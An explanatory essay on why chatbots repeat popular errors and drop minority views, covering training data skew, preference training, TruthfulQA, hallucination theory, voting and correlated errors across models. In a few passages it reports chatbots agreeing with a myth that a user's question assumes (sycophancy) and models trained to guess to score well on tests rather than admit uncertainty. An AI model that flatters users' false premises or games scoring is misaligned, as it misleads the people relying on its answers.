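# Who corrects a chatbot when it repeats a common error, and what happens to minority views

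## How a chatbot comes to say what most of its sources say

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on an enormous collection of human writing to predict which words come next. Some statements appear in that writing far more often than others, and a few of the most common are wrong, so a chatbot can repeat a popular mistake. It can also leave out an opinion that few people hold. This is a different fault, because an opinion need not be right or wrong in the way a factual claim is.

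Most people believe that students learn better when lessons match their preferred learning style, with pictures for "visual" learners and speech for "auditory" ones. *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) found that 93% of the general public in its sample agreed, along with 76% of educators. The evidence for this belief is weak. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) pooled 21 studies and found a small average benefit from matching, but only 26% of the outcome measures showed the pattern the theory needs, in which learners of at least two styles each do better with their own kind of lesson. A chatbot that presents the claim as settled science therefore misstates the evidence. This is a majority-driven error, a false statement that a chatbot makes because the statement is the most common one in its training text, its sources or its raters'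 judgments. An invented error, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that appears in none of the chatbot's sources, such as a reference to a study nobody ran.

People disagree about whether abortion is morally acceptable, and the more common view varies by country. In Pew Research Center's *In 25-country survey, Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens* (2026), half or more of adults in the Latin American and African countries surveyed called abortion morally unacceptable. In most of the European countries, large majorities called it acceptable or said it was not a moral issue. A chatbot that gives only one of these positions makes no factual mistake, but it leaves out the view of a great many people. A minority view is a factual claim or value judgment that few people in a particular group hold, so the term means little unless you specify the group.

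A chatbot may reject a popular myth, such as learning styles, when asked about it directly, but go along with it when a question assumes it is true. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested three free chatbots from early 2025 on 20 myths about the brain and learning. When asked whether each statement was correct, the chatbots erred 26–27% of the time, while educators typically err 40–60% of the time. When the questions took the myth for granted, such as a request for teaching ideas "for my visual learners", the chatbots failed to correct it 51–66% of the time. Those models are well out of date, and the rates cover all 20 myths together. Still, the same model with the same training handled the same myth in two different ways, and explaining how that can happen requires looking at the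 several stages that produce an answer.

### From text to answer

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as a set of probabilities over what could follow any opening passage. Later stages of training change the numbers inside the model that produce these probabilities. Those numbers stay fixed once people are using the finished model, so chatting with it does not change them.

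Writers influence a chatbot in proportion to how much they wrote and how much of it the developers kept, so someone who posts every day counts many times, while someone who never writes online does not count at all. The discussion under a 2023 blog post, *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory*, compared the internet to a bad survey sample, heavily skewed by age, income and country.

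Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured one such skew in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the mostly English text behind three models with open training data and used other language models to sort the documents. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The documents' stances on eight policy issues correlated closely with the models' answers (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the documents caused the answers, but most of the models already leaned the same way after pre-training alone, so later training can hardly be the whole cause.

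After pre-training, the provider (the company that builds or offers the chatbot and controls its training and instructions) usually trains the model on example questions paired with good answers. Preference training follows. People compare or grade the model's answers, and the training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These stages depend on a much smaller group of people than pre-training does: those who wrote the examples, those who rated the answers, and the provider that chose them. In the one model family whose later training data Ceron and colleagues could inspect, political documents were rarer than in pre-training but more lopsided, at roughly 6 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. Preference training can also make an already common answer more dominant.

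Even with careful raters, a provider probably can't entirely avoid taking sides. *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* points out that judging whether an answer is "truthful" or "harmless" takes judgment. The older statistical methods for combining ratings assume that there is one true answer behind all the noisy ratings. Cultural consensus theory, which comes from anthropology, allows for groups of raters with different answers, in which case a single combined score describes none of the groups.

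The provider's written instructions come next. The software places them ahead of the user's question, and they might set a tone, rule out a topic or ask for caution. The provider's staff write them, so a few employees influence every conversation. The user's own words enter at the same point, and a single sentence can greatly change the answer. When Richter and colleagues added a request to correct unsupported assumptions to their loaded questions, the error rate fell from 51–66% to 14–24%. A request to rely on scientific evidence reduced errors far less. The models could evidently give the better answer, but whether they did depended on the wording. The researchers attribute the errors to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user at the expense of accuracy, though they did not test that explanation directly.

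Many chatbots also use retrieval: the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The people who wrote those documents and whoever built the search that ranked them therefore also influence the answer. Newton (2015), in *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education*, searched two research databases as a curious lecturer might. Of 109 recent papers on learning styles, 89% endorsed them, and only one tested whether matching lessons to styles works. (Newton judged the papers alone, but published the list.) Newton, Najabat-Lattif and colleagues (2021), in *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education*, found that 91% of 112 papers on health education started from the same premise. Such papers continue to appear. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (2026), for example,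 acknowledges the criticism but still builds on learning styles. A chatbot that adopted the majority view among such papers would give the wrong answer and cite published papers for it.

A chatbot repeats fewer errors when it answers from better sources. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested models on 50 popular myths and found that they endorsed fewer of them when they were given documents to answer from.

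The last step is sampling, in which software chooses each next piece of text using the model's probabilities. The provider's engineers decide how it chooses. If the software always takes the most likely option, the second most likely never appears, even when its probability is almost as high. With a setting that allows more randomness, it sometimes appears.

### Why the answer is not an average

In pre-training, a model learns which continuation is likely *given a particular beginning*, and different beginnings draw on different parts of the text. Lin grants that pre-training rewards a model for fitting common patterns, but counts the claim that a chatbot reports "the average of the internet" among six common misconceptions.

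In a comment under *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory*, a reader describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 what *Éléments de mathématique*, a famous series of textbooks, had to offer mathematics education, and getting effusive praise. When the reader asked the same about "Bourbaki", the pen name of the group that wrote the books, ChatGPT was less enthusiastic and mentioned their critics. The reader guessed that admirers tend to use the title and detractors the pen name. Two replies prove very little, but neither looks like an average of what mathematicians think of the books.

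Many chatbot answers sound like a bland consensus, which Lin attributes mostly to product choices: cautious sampling, preference training that favors generic phrasing, and the same instructions for everybody. Lin is arguing from other people's studies. Ceron and colleagues also found a political lean in models that had only been pre-trained, which suggests that product choices cannot explain everything. Pre-training gives the answers a direction, which later stages can strengthen or overturn.

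The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows how far later training can change a chatbot's answers. As Lin recounts, its developers trained it under state-mandated constraints, and on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests it refused to answer or gave the Communist Party's position. In the official app, separate filters also cut off or overwrote replies. Because the developers had published the model's weights (the numbers inside it), outside groups could train it further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and the altered versions refused far less often. All of these versions share the same pre-training, so they would have given the same answers if those answers were simply an average of the pre-training text.

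Retrieval can also make an answer better than its typical source. Lin cites figures from a test about scientific literature, on which a system that finds and combines whole papers reached 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for experts with doctorates and full internet access.

Models sometimes differ from people in ways that averaging human judgments would not produce. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared models with adults in 24 countries on obscure New Age statements. People gave more credit to a scientist than to a spiritual leader. The models favored the spiritual leader, but switched to the scientist when the statements used the vocabulary of physics.

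### Four majorities

"What most people say" can refer to at least four different counts:

- The majority of texts is what most documents in a collection state.
- The majority of raters is what most of the people grading a chatbot's answers prefer.
- The majority of a population is what most people in some named place believe.
- The majority of experts is what most people who know the evidence conclude.

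Experts and the public often disagree. On genetically modified food, WSHU (2015) reported a Pew survey in which 88% of scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science called it safe to eat, against 37% of US adults. Pew Research Center (2020) found that about half of people across 20 publics considered such food unsafe. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their default position on this and four other subjects with a settled expert view, including vaccination and free trade. All four models gave the expert position every time.

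The four counts split differently on learning styles, where the public and the journal papers agree but the reviews that examined the evidence disagree with both. If a provider hired its raters from the general public, most would probably see nothing wrong with a reply that endorsed learning styles.

Identifying the experts is harder than it seems. Even among people with a lot of exposure to neuroscience, 78% agreed with the learning-styles claim in the survey by Macdonald and colleagues. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* (Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.7% agreement among 269 university teachers in Ecuador, although this was a convenience sample and can't be generalized to the country. A quarter of these teachers named AI tools as a source of what they knew about the brain and learning. A degree or a teaching post is evidently not enough to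 make someone an expert on this question. The relevant experts are the people who know how researchers have tested the claim, and there are not many of them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) also raises doubt about whether experts' judgments are stable enough to serve as a target for a model.

Where experts have no settled view, Fulay and colleagues found that the models' defaults leaned liberal rather than matching the population's split. The researchers also invented 100 varied American voters and had the models predict how each would vote on increasing immigration. On average, the models predicted that 59% would vote in favor. When the models instead judged what would serve those same voters in the long run, support rose to 92%. By contrast, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested eight models in the role of ordinary people, and most gave legal judgments closer to those of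 lay people than to those of lawyers. So the models do not follow the same majority on every subject.

### Four kinds of minority view

Minority views vary as much as majority views do. Some are factual claims that evidence can settle, and the dissenters are sometimes right, as the critics of learning styles are, though only a small minority of the papers Newton counted take their side. Whether a view is in the minority also depends on the group. Only a small minority of the scientists surveyed think genetically modified food is unsafe, but about half the public in many countries think so.

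No study could show that an unpopular value judgment is mistaken. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026) shows that opponents of the death penalty are a minority of US adults, but not whether they are right. Value disputes also involve factual questions. In the same survey, 49% said that Black people are more likely than White people to receive a death sentence for similar crimes, and 48% said they are not. Sentencing records can help show which group is wrong.

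A minority view can also be the outlook of a small social group, such as a religious community or people with a rare disability. Members may differ from other people in what they would mention first or what they would find odd about the question, rather than in any single disputed claim. A chatbot can get every fact right and still answer as though such people did not exist. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* summarizes research by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models match the opinions of some demographic groups much better than others.

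Finally, some knowledge exists mainly in a less-used language. Everyone in a district may know which local plant is poisonous, but because so few of them have written it down, it counts as a minority view among everyone who writes online. A model that has only counted documents can't distinguish such knowledge from a crank theory, which is also rare. The nearest measurements concern opinion. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites work finding that models predict the public's views on climate policy best in highly developed countries, where the training text is richer.

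## Errors that come from the majority, and how they differ from invented ones

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). When other researchers asked GPT-3, a leading model of 2021, what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

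When a chatbot invents someone's birthday, nothing in the training text favors one wrong date over another, so invented errors like this tend to vary from one attempt to the next. A popular falsehood tends to come back every time, often from several different chatbots, so it is much harder to catch by asking again or asking another chatbot.

### Borderline cases

An error is majority-driven only if the statement is false and the chatbot made it because it was the most common one. The birthdays and the false statement at issue in a Munich court ruling on legal responsibility fail the second condition and are invented errors.

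An outdated fact is harder to classify. Suppose a country elected a new prime minister last month. Almost every document still names the old one, so a chatbot that repeats the old name makes a false statement because it is the most common one. This error meets both conditions. But those documents were accurate when they were written, and one recent news story is enough to fix the answer. A search about a popular myth may only find more copies of it, as it would with the journal papers on learning styles.

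A contested opinion is not a factual error, even when most people hold it. Most US adults favor the death penalty, and a chatbot that agreed with them would be making a factual error only if it also claimed something false, such as that everybody agrees. TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, includes a question about who is "unambiguously" the greatest basketball player of all time, and the reference answer is that people would disagree.

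One answer can also contain both kinds of error. A chatbot might endorse learning styles and cite a study that nobody ran. A reader who looks for the study will catch the invented error but may still believe the myth.

### TruthfulQA and the models of 2021

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made the first large measurement of majority errors that models learn from training text. They called these errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high probability given the model's training text. They expected such errors to get worse as models grew, because a larger model is better at predicting human writing, including the parts where the humans were wrong.

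TruthfulQA contains 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The researchers tested the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided any false statement, so "No comment" passed. Because a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by never answering, they also judged whether each answer was informative.

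The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. That person answered 94% of them truthfully, and 87% of the answers were both truthful and informative.

Larger models generally did worse. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest gave the answer about bad luck.

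The larger models probably did worse because of the questions' content, rather than their form or the way they were selected. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better than smaller ones, as they do on most tests. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores, and the family with the 17% gap had played no part in selecting them. However, Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that GPT-3 answered well, so 58% is a poor guide to how often it repeated myths in everyday use.

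### What the test can still tell you

The trend with size held for models that had learned mostly by imitating text. Kalai and colleagues note that preference training and other later training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In 2025 Lin and colleagues released a new version of TruthfulQA, in which the model picks between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human baseline on this version. Koopman and Zuccon found in 2025 that people were more gullible than the models about popular psychology myths.

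But a high score on the two-choice version doesn't prove much. Namjoo and colleagues built a very simple classifier that never saw the questions. It used six surface features of each answer, such as its length and how many negative words it contained, and still told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It relied mostly on the negative words. In a test about misconceptions, the true answer is often "No, it doesn't", so a model can gain points without knowing anything about mirrors or knuckles. Namjoo and colleagues released a trimmed set of 476 questions on which this method barely works.

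The test has other problems. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of contamination, meaning that test material has ended up in models' training text. A low score would still be a bad sign in a new model, but a high one mainly shows that the model can reject famous myths when asked about them directly. Richter and colleagues show how much can still go wrong when a question takes the myth for granted.

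Specialized subjects may now be a more useful place to look for shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model got 90.5% right, but when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These errors clearly don't scatter like the birthdays, but they may not all come from the majority. Models can pick the same wrong option because many texts state it or merely because it sounds plausible, and the benchmark doesn't separate these causes.

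### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues set out to explain invented errors. Their proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, which excludes popular falsehoods. They proved that even then, pre-training will usually produce a model that makes some false statements.

The proof begins by comparing writing answers with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A model that writes answers has to avoid all the false candidates, so in effect it has to be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine using the model's probabilities to sort an even mixture of the two. They show that its rate of false answers must be at least about twice its error rate at sorting, so a model that can't sort the statements can't reliably write true ones.

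For some facts, a model can't sort true statements from false ones unless the fact was in the training text. You can guess the plural of a word you have never seen before, but you can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. A birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on her list only once has probably missed many others, whereas if she has seen every species dozens of times, her list is probably close to complete. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, the share of training examples whose facts appear exactly once is an estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared.

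The facts seen once are therefore a warning sign, and the model might even have memorized some of them. In a simplified setting, where every question has one correct answer that follows no pattern, Kalai and colleagues proved that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of examples whose question no other example answers, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and ordinary pre-training tends to push it toward zero. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the second and third terms together subtract about two percentage points, so a well-calibrated model would give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. A later theoretical paper, *Innovation*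 (2026), similarly summarizes the original form of this result as a rough equality between a calibrated model's rate of invention and the probability of the facts missing from its training text.

A model could avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely learn to do this because developers tune them to do well on tests that penalize it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

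The proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold in the question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. Someone who is right with probability p then expects p − 9(1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above 0.9, so guessing below that threshold lowers the expected score.

Very little of this applies to popular falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give them one short paragraph, headed "garbage in, garbage out", and no formal treatment. Models seldom invent a wrong birthday for Einstein because so many texts mention the date, but they learn popular falsehoods from the same kind of repetition, such as the claim that a broken mirror brings bad luck.

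The argument about scoring applies only partly here. A model that gives a myth and the truth similar probabilities might express doubt if the scoring allowed it. But a model that gives the myth a 95% probability would clear the 90% threshold and state the myth anyway. It would at least lose nine points for the mistake, provided that the answer key is correct. If the people who wrote the key or the raters believe the myth, the right answer is penalized instead.

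### Voting among many answers

A common way to get more reliable answers out of a model is to draw many of them and keep the most frequent, a technique that researchers call self-consistency. It has a respectable ancestor in the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

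C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n.

| Number of judges | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column applies to popular falsehoods. It follows from the same formula as the middle column, which people usually quote. If each judge is even slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority verdict becomes almost certain to be wrong once there are enough judges.

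Repeated samples from one model are independent only in the sense that the software can draw each answer separately from the same probabilities. As the number of samples grows, a vote among them settles on the answer the model gives most often to that question. Voting removes the random variation, so if that answer is a myth, the chatbot will repeat it more consistently than before.

This is easy to miss in average scores. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of a test's questions, and always repeats a misconception on the remaining third, averages 60%. From Condorcet's table, you might expect a vote over 101 samples to raise that to 98%, but it would reach only about 67%, because voting fixes nearly all the occasional slips and none of the misconceptions.

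Voting does better against invented errors when there are many possible answers. If a model gives the correct date in 30% of its samples and the other 70% are spread over many different dates, the correct date wins easily. If the model hasn't learned the date, voting can't supply it, but disagreement among the samples is a hint that the model is guessing.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting on five open models, drawing 25 answers to each question. On 35 very hard yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, single answers were right 10% to 28% of the time. Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect voting to help at that accuracy, and it didn't help overall. Two models' scores rose and three fell, each by about three points at most. On 100 easier factual questions, one model rose from 74% to 80%, another gained about two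 points, and the other three didn't change. With so few questions, gains of this size could be luck. More random sampling hardly helped, since raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of cases.

A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples, 50 for each case. In one set of results on graduate-level science questions, the samples agreed strongly on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those entries were wrong.

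### Checking one chatbot with another

If one model's samples all share the same misconception, asking a different model works for some problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate answers from one strong model to each problem in several reasoning benchmarks, and compared ways of picking the best. On one benchmark, choosing the model's most frequent answer gave 36.7% correct, while choosing by agreement across different models gave 56.7%. The paper attributes this to differences in the models' errors.

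That is plausible for hard mathematics, where there are many ways to go wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at problems where the most frequent answer was wrong. On one set of difficult competition problems, that answer made up 20% to 63% of all wrong answers, depending on the model. On another set of mathematics problems, it made up 65% to 87%.

Models often give the same wrong answers to knowledge questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company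 had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, and the wrong answers they still choose may well be the tempting ones.

Shared training text can't be the only reason models give the same answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, yet some pairs of models matched more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35.

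How much this weakens a check depends on the error rates as well as on the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so comparing their answers exposes nine out of ten of the stronger model's mistakes. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both accept the same 5%, and the comparison exposes none of the stronger model's mistakes.

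Gorbett and colleagues then measured the overlap in 15 open models. In their written answers, two models both accepted about 13% of false claims. This fell to about 9% when the researchers took verdicts from the models' internal activity, because those readings were more accurate. Pairing models from different families, which many people recommend, lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors. One method of reading the internal activity gave a shared error rate of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, while another gave 8.4% and 8.9%. A more accurate checker would probably help more than one from a different company.

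Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both label "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true, both must be wrong about one of the statements. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to set a minimum on the rate of shared error. This method probably doesn't catch many popular myths, however, because a model that has learned a myth well will label it true and its opposite false, which produces no contradiction.

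Adding more checkers helps less than you would hope because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), converts this to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best model alone, even though at least one model was right for 98.4% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 frontier models and similarly found that combining models rarely beat the best one unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

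A disagreement between two chatbots is worth investigating. Agreement is decent evidence that an answer isn't a random slip or an invented detail, such as a made-up birthday, but weak evidence that it isn't a popular myth. Checking for a myth requires new information, such as a document that reports how researchers tested the claim.

### Finding a minority that is right

If some model nearly always has the right answer, as in the Colombian law result, can we pick out that answer without already knowing it? Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method for groups of people. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everybody else will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

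Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg realize that most people don't, so they expect to be outnumbered. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers, in which 80% vote yes and predict on average that 95% will do so, while 20% vote no and predict that 80% will vote yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. The actual yes vote is lower, at 80%, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

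Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't achieve this, because the people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues explain why the predictions help by imagining two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say so. In the other it isn't, but 60% say it is. People know roughly how the votes would fall in each world but not which world they live in, so their predictions land between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, below the predictions, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

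Prelec and colleagues proved that under these idealized conditions the method always selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. In practice, people have to answer honestly, and some of them must have the relevant evidence and realize that others lack it. If the evidence is misleading, the method will select a wrong answer. Across 490 questions put to real people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

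The method is unlikely to reject a myth that almost everyone believes. In the survey where 93% of the public endorsed learning styles, it would reject the claim only if respondents had predicted, on average, that more than 93% would endorse it.

With language models, the method has mostly failed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had their five models predict what percentage of language models would answer yes, and the surprisingly popular answer did not consistently beat a majority vote. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tried the method with four models on 871 code-review items and found it slightly but significantly less accurate than plain voting, though it gave better estimates of how likely each answer was to be right.

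There are two explanations for the failure, and they don't fit together very well. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is less to gain with models because they are generally more capable than human crowds and have less of the bias that the method corrects. The paper's main analysis assumes that the models' errors are independent given the correct answer. Liu and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point instead to shared training, which makes an informed minority rare. A human crowd may include a few people who have lived in Harrisburg, but models that learned from much the same text are less likely to include a comparable minority. The measurements of correlated errors favor this second explanation, at least for popular falsehoods.

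The models in the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was true. The researchers suggest using a predicted consensus as a signal to look something up, particularly on questions where a shared mistake would be harmful.

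## How training and sampling shrink minority views

Suppose 80% of a provider's raters prefer one answer to a question and 20% prefer another. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that the usual form of preference training pushes the chatbot toward giving the second answer roughly one time in a million, rather than one time in five.

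If the two answers are opinions, the minority view almost disappears. If they are factual claims and the 80% are mistaken, the chatbot repeats the majority's error almost every time. The mathematics is the same in both cases because training receives only the ratings.

### From ratings to probabilities

Preference training usually starts with raters choosing between two answers to the same question. Call the share who pick the first answer p.

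The developers then train a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. It assumes that the scores a and b of two answers are related to the raters' choices by

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Fitting the reward model to the ratings therefore sets the gap between the two scores to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.39 for an 80/20 split and 0.20 for a 55/45 split.

Finally, the developers train the chatbot to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the chatbot as it was before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

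The best possible trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability in the reference model) × p^(1/β)

where p now stands for the share of raters who prefer that particular answer. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, odds of 4 to 1 among the raters become 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1, in the chatbot.

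| Raters who prefer the majority answer | Its probability if β = 1 | If β = 0.5 | If β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

At β = 0.01, even the 55/45 split leaves the minority answer with about one chance in 500 million.

The penalty has so little effect because it is small compared with the scores. In the 80/20 example, if the reference model gives each answer half the time, switching entirely to the majority answer raises the average score by 0.69, half of the 1.39 gap. The divergence is also 0.69, but multiplying it by β reduces it to 0.069, so the gain is ten times the penalty.

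The 70% row shows what could happen with a popular myth. If 70% of raters share a misconception and prefer the answer that repeats it, the false answer gets 99.98%. In principle, the reference model can prevent this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting model is already confident in its own answer. But by Slocum and colleagues' formula, it would have to be extremely confident. If the reference model gave the true answer 99% of the time, these raters would still bring the false one up to about 98%. The true answer would stay ahead only if the reference model gave it more than 99.98% of the time. (In that case, raters would hardly ever see the false answer, so they'd have few chances to reward it.)

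The reference model can also leave the majority's answer underrepresented. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that the reference model gives only 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, training raises that answer's probability to about 45%, still below its share among the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out more generally that the optimum isn't always more concentrated than human answers, because this depends on the scores, the reference model and the human answers used for comparison.

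### How closely real models follow the formula

The formula gives the endpoint of an ideal training run. Developers stop before they get there, and a reward model learns from many questions at once, so it may never learn the exact split on any one of them. Providers also use other methods. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) notes that one major provider has a model judge answers against a short list of written principles. The paper also points out that providers disclose little about the process, so outsiders generally can't put real numbers into the formula for a commercial chatbot.

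Some results from deployed models suggest that raters' beliefs don't fully determine the models' answers. For example, the models that Fulay and colleagues tested gave answers that matched scientists' views on genetically modified food, despite widespread public doubts. The raters may have followed written guidelines or judged mostly by tone and detail, or the reference models may have already strongly favored the experts' views.

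The direction of the effect has better support. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one side or the other of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual choice and one that favors the group. Models trained on example answers soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also favored that side on questions about work and family, which were excluded from training. In preference training, a weaker penalty made the trained side more dominant, as the formula predicts.

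The training also made it harder to get the opposing view on request. At first the models could answer from either point of view when told to, but after enough training they gave the trained answer whatever the instruction. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the opposing view. But when the researchers gave Llama-3.1 a little extra training on matching answers to views, its success at answering from either view on request rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained default.

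These experiments were deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say the results don't describe deployed models. In the main preference-training runs, every simulated rating favored the same side, so the runs can't show how much a split such as 80/20 would widen.

Training on example answers may remove more variety than preference training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. It measured how much 16 answers to the same question differed in meaning. In the version that reasons at length before answering, training on example answers removed 62% of the original variety, while preference training removed 4%. In the version that answers directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. Other models had written the example answers, and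 only two had written those for the reasoning version, which probably explains much of its larger loss.

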